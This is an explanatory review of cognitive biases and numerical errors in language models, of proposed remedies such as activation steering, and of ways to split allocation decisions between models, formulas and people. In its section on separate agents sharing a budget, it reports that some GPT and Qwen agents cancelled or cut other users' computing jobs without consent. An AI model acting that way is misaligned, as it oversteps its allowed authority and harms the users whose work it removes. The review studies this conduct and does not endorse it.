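In December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% of criticisms from newer models were relevant, up from 15%, mainly because the criticisms contained fewer fabrications and reflected its research more accurately. It hadn't repeated the test systematically, and all the models involved are now old. In GiveWell's online discussion of the results, a staff member predicted that a first pass by a model would be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026.

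In the same discussion, a reader asked whether researchers would have found more by spending the time reading the literature themselves. The staff member replied that GiveWell hadn't rigorously compared the two, but thought the models were worth using on less familiar subjects and not on bed nets or vaccinations. The closest thing to a comparison was the work on seasonal malaria drugs, because a human team was also critiquing it at the time. The models raised some of the same concerns about monitoring that the team raised in its review, which took several weeks. This overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the models missed.

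Thelwall and colleagues had a firmer basis for comparison when they tested a model on a British funder's applications, because they could measure how often reviewers agreed with one another as well as with the model. GiveWell could get similar evidence by having a model criticise a random half of its next reports and giving researchers the same amount of time to criticise the other half. Someone who doesn't know the source of each criticism would then judge which ones matter.

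## Experiments on causes and corrections

Laboratory experiments, unlike Anthropic's trials with its office shop, let researchers change one thing at a time, including a model's training data and the numbers it computes internally. Researchers can therefore test why an error occurs and whether a remedy works. Most of these experiments use small open-weight models because outside researchers can't examine the internal computations of the leading commercial ones.

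### Four possible causes

The errors in earlier sections could have several causes, and each cause predicts a different pattern.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Patterns copied from human text | Models err in the same direction as people, even before fine-tuning |
| Training on human approval | Errors appear or grow during fine-tuning and favour answers that raters like |
| The way a model splits and represents numbers | Errors depend on digits, notation and units, whatever the question is about |
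| Failure to apply a known rule | The model gets each step right separately but the whole task wrong |

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of initial training and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, repeated this with three random seeds, and scored every version on 32 biases. Versions that shared a starting model had more similar scores than versions that shared fine-tuning data, which suggests that the biases come more from initial training than from the fine-tuning data.

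This doesn't prove that human text is the cause, because the two starting models also differ in design. The paper also compares scores before and after fine-tuning for three biases, and both models showed little of these biases beforehand. One of the three is a form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its usual fine-tuning, while OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out the bias, and the starting model influenced its direction.

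Simple copying also can't explain why framing pushed the models in Kraishan's test in the opposite direction from people, or why only the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 strongly preferred inaction in Cheung and colleagues' experiment. It is still a good candidate explanation for anchoring, which pushed Kraishan's models in the same direction as people.

### Measuring an anchor's influence

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, looked for anchoring in the output probabilities of six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. The models were asked questions such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. Each prompt had four parts: a scene (a spinner stopping at a number), a question about whether the true figure is higher or lower, a request for an estimate, and the anchor itself.

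1. Insert a low anchor, such as 10, and record the probability that the model assigns to every answer from 0% to 100%.
2. Rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and use them to calculate the model's average answer.
3. Do the same with a high anchor, such as 65. The difference between the two averages is the anchoring effect.
4. Remove parts of the prompt in every possible combination. The other three parts can be present or absent in eight ways. For each of these, measure how much adding the anchor changes the logarithm of each answer's probability. The mean of the eight changes is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure borrowed from the study of voting power.
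5. Average the Banzhaf values over all 101 answers, and compare the results for the high and low anchors.

The high anchor usually raised the estimate. The median effect across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 points for people in the 1974 experiment, which asked a different question. The effect mostly persisted with other pairs of anchors. But the Banzhaf values, which measure the anchor's contribution, often moved in the opposite direction. For example, GPT-Neo-125M's estimates generally rose with the higher anchor while the anchor's measured contribution fell.

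This mismatch isn't surprising, because an estimate depends on how the probability is divided among the answers, whereas the last step averages over all of them. An anchor that made 65% much more likely and 10% much less likely could leave that average unchanged. The study therefore shows that anchors shift the whole distribution of possible answers, but it doesn't show how, and Valencia-Clavijo doesn't claim to have found a mechanism.

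### How models compare numbers

Some models, including Qwen2.5-7B, process each digit as a separate token, so they have to combine the digits before they can use the number. They seem to do this well. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that models of different sizes and families represent numbers in nearly the same wave-like code, which stays accurate throughout the network.

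Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, used a method called patching to trace how Qwen2.5-7B picks the larger of two two-digit numbers. They ran the model on 60 and 10 and saved its internal activity, the values it computes as it processes text. They then ran it on 3 and 10 and inserted part of the saved activity. If the answer changes, the inserted part matters to the comparison. When the patch worked, the model answered 3 rather than 60, so the inserted activity must have carried the information that the first number was larger, not the number itself.

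Researchers patched one component at a time to work out how the model compares two numbers. The model represents the size of each number as a point along a line. It copies the first number's point to the place where it processes the second, and combines the two so that both can still be read. Some neurons then compare the numbers within narrow ranges, and later neurons merge these comparisons into one result.

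Models make many more errors when comparing numbers written in different notations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 50–70% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts which number is larger from a model's internal activity. It was right more than 90% of the time for each of the seven small models, so their internal activity contained the right answer even when they answered wrongly.

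That comparison favors the probe, which had trained on many such questions, while the models saw only one example. After fine-tuning on the task, the models' own answers were right 92% of the time on average. Rewarding accurate internal comparisons during fine-tuning raised this to 95%.

Units cause similar errors. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models on pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when the quantities differed greatly but fell sharply when they were close. They then looked for formulas to predict how strongly a small Qwen3 model preferred one length to the other. For close pairs, which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76% of the variation, while the true difference in length explained 2%. The model seems to have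 weighed "110 is more than 1.2" against "metres are longer than centimetres" instead of converting the lengths to the same unit.

Someone who uses a small model to compare quotes or doses can avoid this error by first converting everything to the same unit and notation. But these results don't explain why estimates move toward a random number, or why models order too many newspapers, since the numbers in those tasks are already in a common form.

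### Correct facts and wrong decisions

GPT-4 sometimes calculated the best number of newspapers to order and then chose a different number. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of failure the knowing-doing gap.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tried to separate reading from deciding with generated household and customer-service situations in which a procedure determines the right action from four facts. SimpleJev-27B always chose correctly when given only those facts, but only 55% of the time when given the full record of events. Appending irrelevant facts lowered its accuracy to 45%. In more than half of its errors from the full record, the model acted on a fact the procedure didn't use, so it mainly had trouble picking out the relevant facts. A short list of those facts would probably help such a model more than a reminder of the procedure.

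GPT-6.1 also scored 100% when given only the facts and 92.8% when given the full record. But it had read all four facts correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors, so failure to use facts it had read correctly can explain less than a third of them.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Qwen2.5 7B detected only 45.1% of the hazards in clinical cases written by physicians, although a probe of its internal activity scored a hazardous case higher than a safe one 98.2% of the time. The paper subtracts the first figure from the second to get a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. A model could rank every case correctly and still miss half the hazards if its threshold for flagging them is too high. The paper concludes that methods for altering a model's internal activity couldn't correct the errors.

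### Steering a model away from bias

*CogBias*, from April 2026, claims more success with internal changes. The study asked each question in two versions to measure four groups of biases: errors of judgement such as anchoring, dependence on the order of two texts being compared, social stereotypes, and a preference for the first option in opinion questions. The order of the two texts affected the model's choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B.

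The researchers then tried to reduce the biases in Llama and Qwen with a technique called activation steering.

1. Write two versions of many prompts, one with advice to trust a mental shortcut and one with advice to doubt it.
2. Run the model on both, and record its activity at one layer (a stage of processing) as a long list of numbers.
3. Average the lists for each version and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that distinguishes trusting the shortcut from doubting it.
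4. While the model answers new questions, subtract a multiple of this direction from its activity. A larger multiple means stronger steering.

The paper reports that steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32%. Llama's scores on 25 tests of other abilities fell by less than 1 percentage point on average. Qwen's fell by 19.0 points when it was steered against judgement biases and by 10.8 when it was steered against order effects. Its score on one set of medical exam questions fell by 50.5 points.

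The large reductions in Llama's bias came from steering multiples of 1.6 to 3.0, but its other abilities were tested at a multiple of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5–9%. In an early trial, a multiple of 0.5 cut accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, from 100% to 6.7%, and multiples of 1.0 and above cut it to zero. Strong steering may therefore have removed bias largely by stopping the models from answering sensibly.

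The researchers also steered the models in 100 random directions and found no significant difference from the learned direction in any of eight comparisons. They argue that the learned directions still worked slightly better overall, but most of the effect seems to come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two. A November 2026 study by Jhang tested a similar method on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning settings. The models gave either one answer or five estimates with weights, which Jhang averaged. For example, when asked for one answer, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and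 averaged 1.925%.

There were five experiments:

- **Anchoring.** Models saw a number 1.5 times the true value, or the true value divided by 1.5. On Jhang's index, 0 means that the estimate ignored the number and 1 that it moved in full proportion. When the number was random, asking for several estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 barely anchored in the first place.
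- **Hindsight.** People who learn an outcome tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. When Jhang revealed the outcome and told the models to set it aside, four of the six settings made the opposite error. Gemini at high reasoning rated outcomes 4.0 percentage points less likely than it had without knowing them, and asking for several estimates changed this to 0.5 points more likely. In another version, models could use the outcome, so the right answer was close to 100%. There the method increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points and reduced Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2.
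- **Base rates.** Single answers were already almost perfect. The method added about 1 point of error for Sonnet 5.5 and slightly reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's.
- **Conjunction.** The method had no confirmed effect. What did help was asking about a combination and its parts in one prompt instead of separately. This lowered the combination's probability relative to one of its parts by 2.3–3.4 points in four settings.
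- **Defaults.** Models judged which of two options was better for someone when a label marked one as the current choice or the default. They knew that the label was random. Neither the labels nor the method had a confirmed effect, though advice from an informed person moved every model's answers by more than 5 points.

Jhang specified 45 tests in advance. Eleven confirmed a difference, but only one difference, the increase in gpt-oss-120b's error, was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had chosen as meaningful.

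A follow-up tested four other setups, using Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6, on base-rate problems and framing problems. All four setups allowed calculation and ran without built-in reasoning. In the framing problems, models combined the results of two groups, given as either success rates or failure rates. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| What the prompt requested | Base-rate problems | Framing problems |
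|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| One estimate after step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Using several estimates helped with framing problems, mostly because Gemma improved a lot, but plain arithmetic did better on both kinds of problem. However, the results depend on the exact instructions. In an earlier trial, a fixed three-line template for updating a probability reduced Nemotron's average error on base-rate stories from 24.1 to 16.7 points but raised GPT-4o mini's from 15.7 to 25.4.

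### Bias, noise and new tasks

The table compares five common remedies by whether they act on bias or noise and whether they carry over to new tasks.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Does it carry over to new tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be unbiased | Bias, which it sometimes increases | Not reliably |
| Longer reasoning | Bias, mainly in problems with a calculable answer | To similar calculations, but not to bias in general |
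| Reordering options | Position bias, which it cancels or turns into noise | Yes, to other lists, but only for position bias |
| Averaging runs | Noise | Yes, but any bias remains |
| Fine-tuning | Bias on the trained task | Partly, to similar tasks |

Instructions are the easiest correction to apply, but their effects are the least predictable. In *CogBias*, a warning to think carefully and objectively greatly reduced the preference for the first option in opinion questions, but it made answers to judgement questions 4.4 percentage points less accurate. Among the judgement questions, accuracy rose by 6.6 points on framing and fell by 21.0 points on choices between immediate and later rewards. In Bini and colleagues' experiments, telling models to act as rational investors helped by only a few points. Where possible, it is safer to withhold misleading information, such as the old labels in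 Kapetanovic and colleagues' test, than to tell a model to ignore it.

Longer reasoning helped when there was a calculation to do, as in Jhang's follow-up, but it did not reliably reduce the biases in Kraishan's workplace scenarios. In Jhang's hindsight experiment, Gemini's error was 4.0 points at the high reasoning setting and 1.9 points at the low one.

If being listed first adds a fixed amount to an option's score, showing a pair in both orders cancels the bias, because each option receives that amount once. A longer list needs one run per option, so that each option appears in every position once. The cancellation is only approximate if the effect of position depends on which options are in the list.

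Averaging is limited by how closely the errors resemble one another. If each answer's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of N answers is

σ²/N + ρσ² × (N − 1)/N

which never falls below ρσ², however many answers one collects. On Fermi questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič measured correlations of 0.70 to 0.95. Even at 0.70, averaging thirty answers reduces the variance by only 29%. For this reason, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines a diverse crowd as one whose errors are weakly correlated, not just one whose answers differ.

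Discussion might make averaging more useful, but the evidence conflicts. On the Fermi questions, accuracy barely changed when models revised their answers after talking to one another. But in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models made estimates from 14 pictures of jars, and the average of 12 estimates that groups had agreed on was much more accurate than the average of 36 separate estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that Fermi estimates offer few intermediate steps for models to check. Pictures may offer more, which could explain the difference.

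Fine-tuning produced some of the largest gains, such as the rise from 57% to 92% in Yuchi and colleagues' number comparisons, but the training and test questions were of the same kind. It might also correct biases that come from human raters. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) presents a method that changes how rational each human judgement is assumed to be during training. After training with this method on many biased judgements, a model answered 67.6% of 29,000 test cases correctly, up from 42.4%. Some of that gain may have come from practice with similar questions. On a second test of only 21 questions, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

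Evidence that fine-tuning carries over to cases it didn't cover comes mostly from work on stereotypes. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) turned five methods that psychologists use against prejudice into training examples and instructions for revising answers. These reduced bias by up to 14.8% on types of stereotype that weren't in the training. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found that some other fine-tuning methods worked well on particular datasets but poorly on the rest. The closest evidence on allocation is Wang and Xu's training on coloured balls, which carried over only to very similar tasks.

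## Dividing allocation decisions between models, formulas and people

None of these corrections makes a model free of systematic error. But an organisation with grants or hospital beds to allocate doesn't need a faultless model, only one that does better than whoever would otherwise decide. The argument for handing over the decision has four steps:

1. The people who allocate things now are biased too, and their decisions are noisy.
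2. A model is cheap to run and easier to test than an official.
3. Once a test has measured a bias, the organisation can correct it.
4. A tested and corrected model will therefore allocate better than people do.

### Officials as the comparison

There is good evidence that people's judgments are noisy. In 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge some of the same papers. Based on figures in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), one committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other accepted. But this noise doesn't by itself make a model the better judge. On papers too recent to be in its training data, the study's automated reviewer matched committee decisions about as well as people did (66% for both, averaging the rates for accepted and rejected papers).

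Models seem to be less noisy than people. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, by researchers at the University of Lausanne and Nanyang Technological University, compared GPT-4o and two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 with people selling items by auction over 60 rounds. In each round, the seller set a reserve price, the lowest they would accept, from 0 to 100. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever was higher. People's reserve prices had a standard deviation of 23, compared with 8 to 12 for the models. The models also earned slightly more per round, 33.0–34.5 compared with 32.8 for people.

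But the models' steadier prices were mostly too low. The best reserve is about 42 under the experiment's lower pattern of bids and about 63 under the higher one, however many people are bidding. The models' reserves averaged 16 to 23, and people's averaged 27. With only one bidder, GPT-4o set an average reserve of 2. Under the lower pattern, that reserve earns about 1.5 on average, while a reserve of 42 earns about 10.5.

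Nanyang Technological University's summary, *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, also says that models often react more strongly than people to small changes in a situation. In the auctions, however, the models reacted less. As the number of bidders rose from four to ten, which should make no difference, the models' average prices stayed between 20 and 26 while people's rose to nearly 40. Instructions to seek risk did raise the models' prices, and the summary may be referring to the "complex irregularities" that the published abstract of *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* mentions after such instructions.

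The clearest advantage of models is that they are easier to test than people. Young and Matthews could show a model the same emergency patient twice with only the name and gender changed, which is hard to do with a nurse who remembers the first case. But a test result may not last. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), models chose between two computer servers. GPT-6 Luna chose the first server 27% of the time in one batch of tests and 52% of the time in a later batch under the same condition.

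The third step holds for simple errors. If a model scores every application half a point too high, subtracting half a point fixes it. Correcting an error that varies from case to case requires many checked cases, and an agency that refuses an applicant seldom learns what its help would have achieved. A correction to a program stays until someone changes the program, but a correction to people can wear off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

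Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth doesn't follow from them, because they compare one model with one official, while an agency that adopts a model usually replaces many officials at once.

### One model in place of many officials

Suppose 100 local offices each estimate how many emergency beds their area needs, with no bias and a typical error of 10 beds. If their errors are independent, the average error is typically 1 bed per office, so the national total is off by about 100 beds. If the correlation between each pair of offices' errors is 0.5, the formula for averaging a model's correlated answers gives a typical average error of √(10²/100 + 0.5 × 10² × 99/100), or about 7.1 beds per office and 710 beds in total. Each office's typical error is 10 beds in both cases, so testing a single office wouldn't reveal the difference.

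*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the concern about shared scoring rules in 2021. They showed that using the same rule can look best to each decision-maker and still lower overall welfare. Officials' errors aren't independent either, because they share training, guidance and prejudices. The comparison between models and officials depends on whose errors are more alike, and there is much better evidence about models' errors than about officials'.

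Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since people would also tend to fall for the same tempting wrong answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree because the same questions are hard for them, so whether their agreement is excessive depends on the baseline.

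When language models share errors, they can all reject the same applicant. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a different language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all pick the same people. Some of the applicants without interviews would be unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection is a mistake.

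A second simulation, in which each firm had one post to fill and each applicant could accept only one offer, gave more reassuring results. When all firms shared one model, successful applicants got jobs they ranked higher, because those with offers had many to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job with the shared model but increased it sevenfold when firms chose at random, so the shared model put people with less time to apply at less of a disadvantage. But firms did worse with a shared model than with a mixture of models. They did best when each used a recent model, though recent models' errors are more alike than those of models picked at random.

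In Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, the loss came entirely from agents choosing alike. Nine agents each had one job and one last chance to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. An outdated report listed A as unavailable, but every agent saw a record of a request that A had just completed, and none could see the others' choices. Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their jobs to A and completed about six. Sending seven jobs to A and two to B would have completed eight. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but favoured B and completed 4.9.

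The researchers then put a random number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. Sol completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. Gemini's average rose from 5.5 to 7.25. The overall share of jobs sent to A hardly changed, so the gain came from making the agents' choices less alike. Haiku and Luna kept sending almost every job to A. An agency could get a similar benefit more reliably by drawing lots among applicants whose scores are close.

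### Separate agents and one shared budget

Giving each person a separate agent creates other problems when the agents draw on the same resource, though it might seem safer if identical decisions cause losses. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could exchange messages. The comparison used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

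In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their computing jobs. An Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, though runs where this happened usually scored higher.

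Agents had to fit urgent patients into a fully booked clinic by moving routine appointments and rebooking the displaced patients. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol's coordinator succeeded in 92.6% of cases and its team in 56.9%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 96.8% and 92.8%, so most of the earlier gap came from spreading the facts over several calls. Opus 5's team trailed its coordinator by about 12 percentage points even with complete information, often because it booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

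Teams improved with the right rules. Three instructions, including one to book urgent patients the same day, raised Opus 5's success in the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%. Its coordinator reached 84.3%, but seems to have run without those instructions. In group orders and bookings, a user's request usually reached the agent that completed the purchase, but often too late for the agent to read it. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed runs into successes, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them without changes.

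These results limit where an organisation can use different models to reduce shared errors. Two hospitals with separate calendars can use different models without making coordination harder. Within one hospital, it is probably better to start with a single agent that sees every request.

### Stock orders by formula, model and person

Baek and colleagues instead tested splitting a single decision between a formula, a model and a person. Their formula estimates demand from past sales and uses the costs to set a target stock level. They combined it with Gemini 3 Flash in two ways: the model received the formula's recommended order and made the final decision, or the model forecast demand and the formula turned the forecast into an order. A score of 1 means meeting all demand with nothing left over.

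| Method | All 1,320 problems | Real sales data, fixed delivery time | Deliveries late or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Formula advises, model decides | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Model forecasts, formula decides | 0.501 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

When deliveries took a fixed time, the best approach was to have the model forecast demand and the formula set the orders. When demand rose steadily, this combination scored 0.791, compared with 0.626 for the formula alone. The more control the model had over orders, the less they responded to costs. But when deliveries could go missing, the formula still counted lost stock as on its way and ordered too little, so it was better to let the model make the final decision.

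In the second part, 69 people in a classroom ordered stock for three products from a clothing retailer's records, with a different kind of help for each product.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula advises, person decides | 0.466 |
| Formula advises, model decides | 0.482 |
| The same, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Formula and model advise, person decides | 0.534 |

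People contributed most when they made the final decision each time. They tended to depart from the model's advice after demand jumped, after deliveries went missing, and when they expected a seasonal change, such as low demand for blazers in summer.

Baek and colleagues showed that the average did not rise only because weaker players copied the model while stronger ones ignored it. They could show this even though no one played the same product both with and without the model. Suppose that 70% of people would score 0.5 or less whether they worked alone or left the decision to the model, but only 40% would score that low when working with it. Then at least 30% must do better working with the model than they would under either alternative. By this method, at least 30–60% of people gained from working with the model, depending on the product.

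The experiment covers only three products, and on one of them the average gain was slightly negative. Participants always had the formula's advice, so the experiment didn't test their unaided judgement. People may have less to add now, since Baek later found that GPT-5.6 Sol could write near-optimal ordering programs when given a full description of the problem.

### Reviewers who catch errors and reviewers who adopt them

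Human review may work unusually well in stock control, because players soon see the results of their decisions. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, in one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the assistant followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

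At those rates, review can do more harm than good. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers who reject 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones correct at most 2% of all cases and introduce errors in up to 6.6%. Review breaks even only when the model is wrong about 27% of the time. For comparison, the best score on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test about American food benefits, was 76.93% in October. Caseworkers know their field and would presumably reject wrong answers more selectively than people solving puzzles, so the break-even point should be lower for them.

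Motivation helps people reject faulty advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants rejected 42% of faulty advice instead of 20% when they earned 20 cents for a right answer and learned at once whether they were right. An official who decides on grants rarely gets such feedback.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied rulings against people who never answer a lawsuit, which a court should grant only if the claim meets certain requirements. Unassisted people were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement. People with the assistant adopted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. One likely reason is that they could check its answers against the documents. *Trusting the Tool* (2026)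 cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an answer was easier than working it out.

The way a system presents its advice also affects how accurately people decide. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people only the evidence a model had gathered, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right and did not lower it when the model was wrong. Showing more of the model's opinion raised accuracy further when the model was right but lowered it when the model was wrong. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) asked people which legal provision some online content broke. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 74% of the time with "evaluative" help, meant to support their own weighing of the options, and 46% of the time with a conventional explanation of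 the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance.

People can become worse reviewers when the model they are reviewing is better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when given a higher-quality one, apparently because they stopped paying attention. Having a model check its own work isn't a good substitute for human review. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing itself rejected 35% of its correct answers and made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family.

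### Three arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Errors it stops | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The model extracts facts and a formula allocates | Effects of list order and wording on the final choice; inconsistent weights | Misread facts; facts the formula has no place for; a bad formula |
| The model proposes and a person decides | Absurd proposals; unusual cases that the person recognises | Plausible mistakes; good candidates the model never put forward |
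| The model decides and people can appeal | Wrongful refusals that the applicant notices and can disprove | Wrongful approvals; refusals that nobody challenges |

The first arrangement depends on the model extracting the right information. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child-welfare agency, models could not correctly identify which case notes bore on a family's goals, and did worse as cases became more complex. A formula would carry such an omission into the family's score. Writing the formula can also introduce mistakes. Models convert benefit rules into code better when the rules are simple, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which recommends that people review the result. Like a shared model, a shared formula repeats its errors wherever it is used, but applicants can read the formula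 and dispute its weights.

The law often requires a person to be involved. European data-protection law provides for human intervention in certain automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the United States, Anthropic and the non-profit Code for America are developing a tool to help staff apply food-benefit rules, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026). Someone who sees only a model's shortlist can't reconsider the people it left out, and for a funder those may be the more serious mistakes. Alternatively, people can decide first and a model can flag decisions to recheck. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) used models this way to check researchers' selection of studies for a review, and found human errors that would otherwise have excluded evidence.

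Appeals help only the people who file them. If a model wrongly refuses 50 people, 20 of them appeal and 15 win, 35 still go without. With a fixed budget, the money for the 15 has to come from a reserve or from someone else. Appeals can also be slow. The humanities scholars waited more than a year for their ruling. Nobody appeals against a grant they shouldn't have received, so an agency that adjusts its model only after successful appeals will gradually make it too generous, unless it also checks a random sample of approvals.
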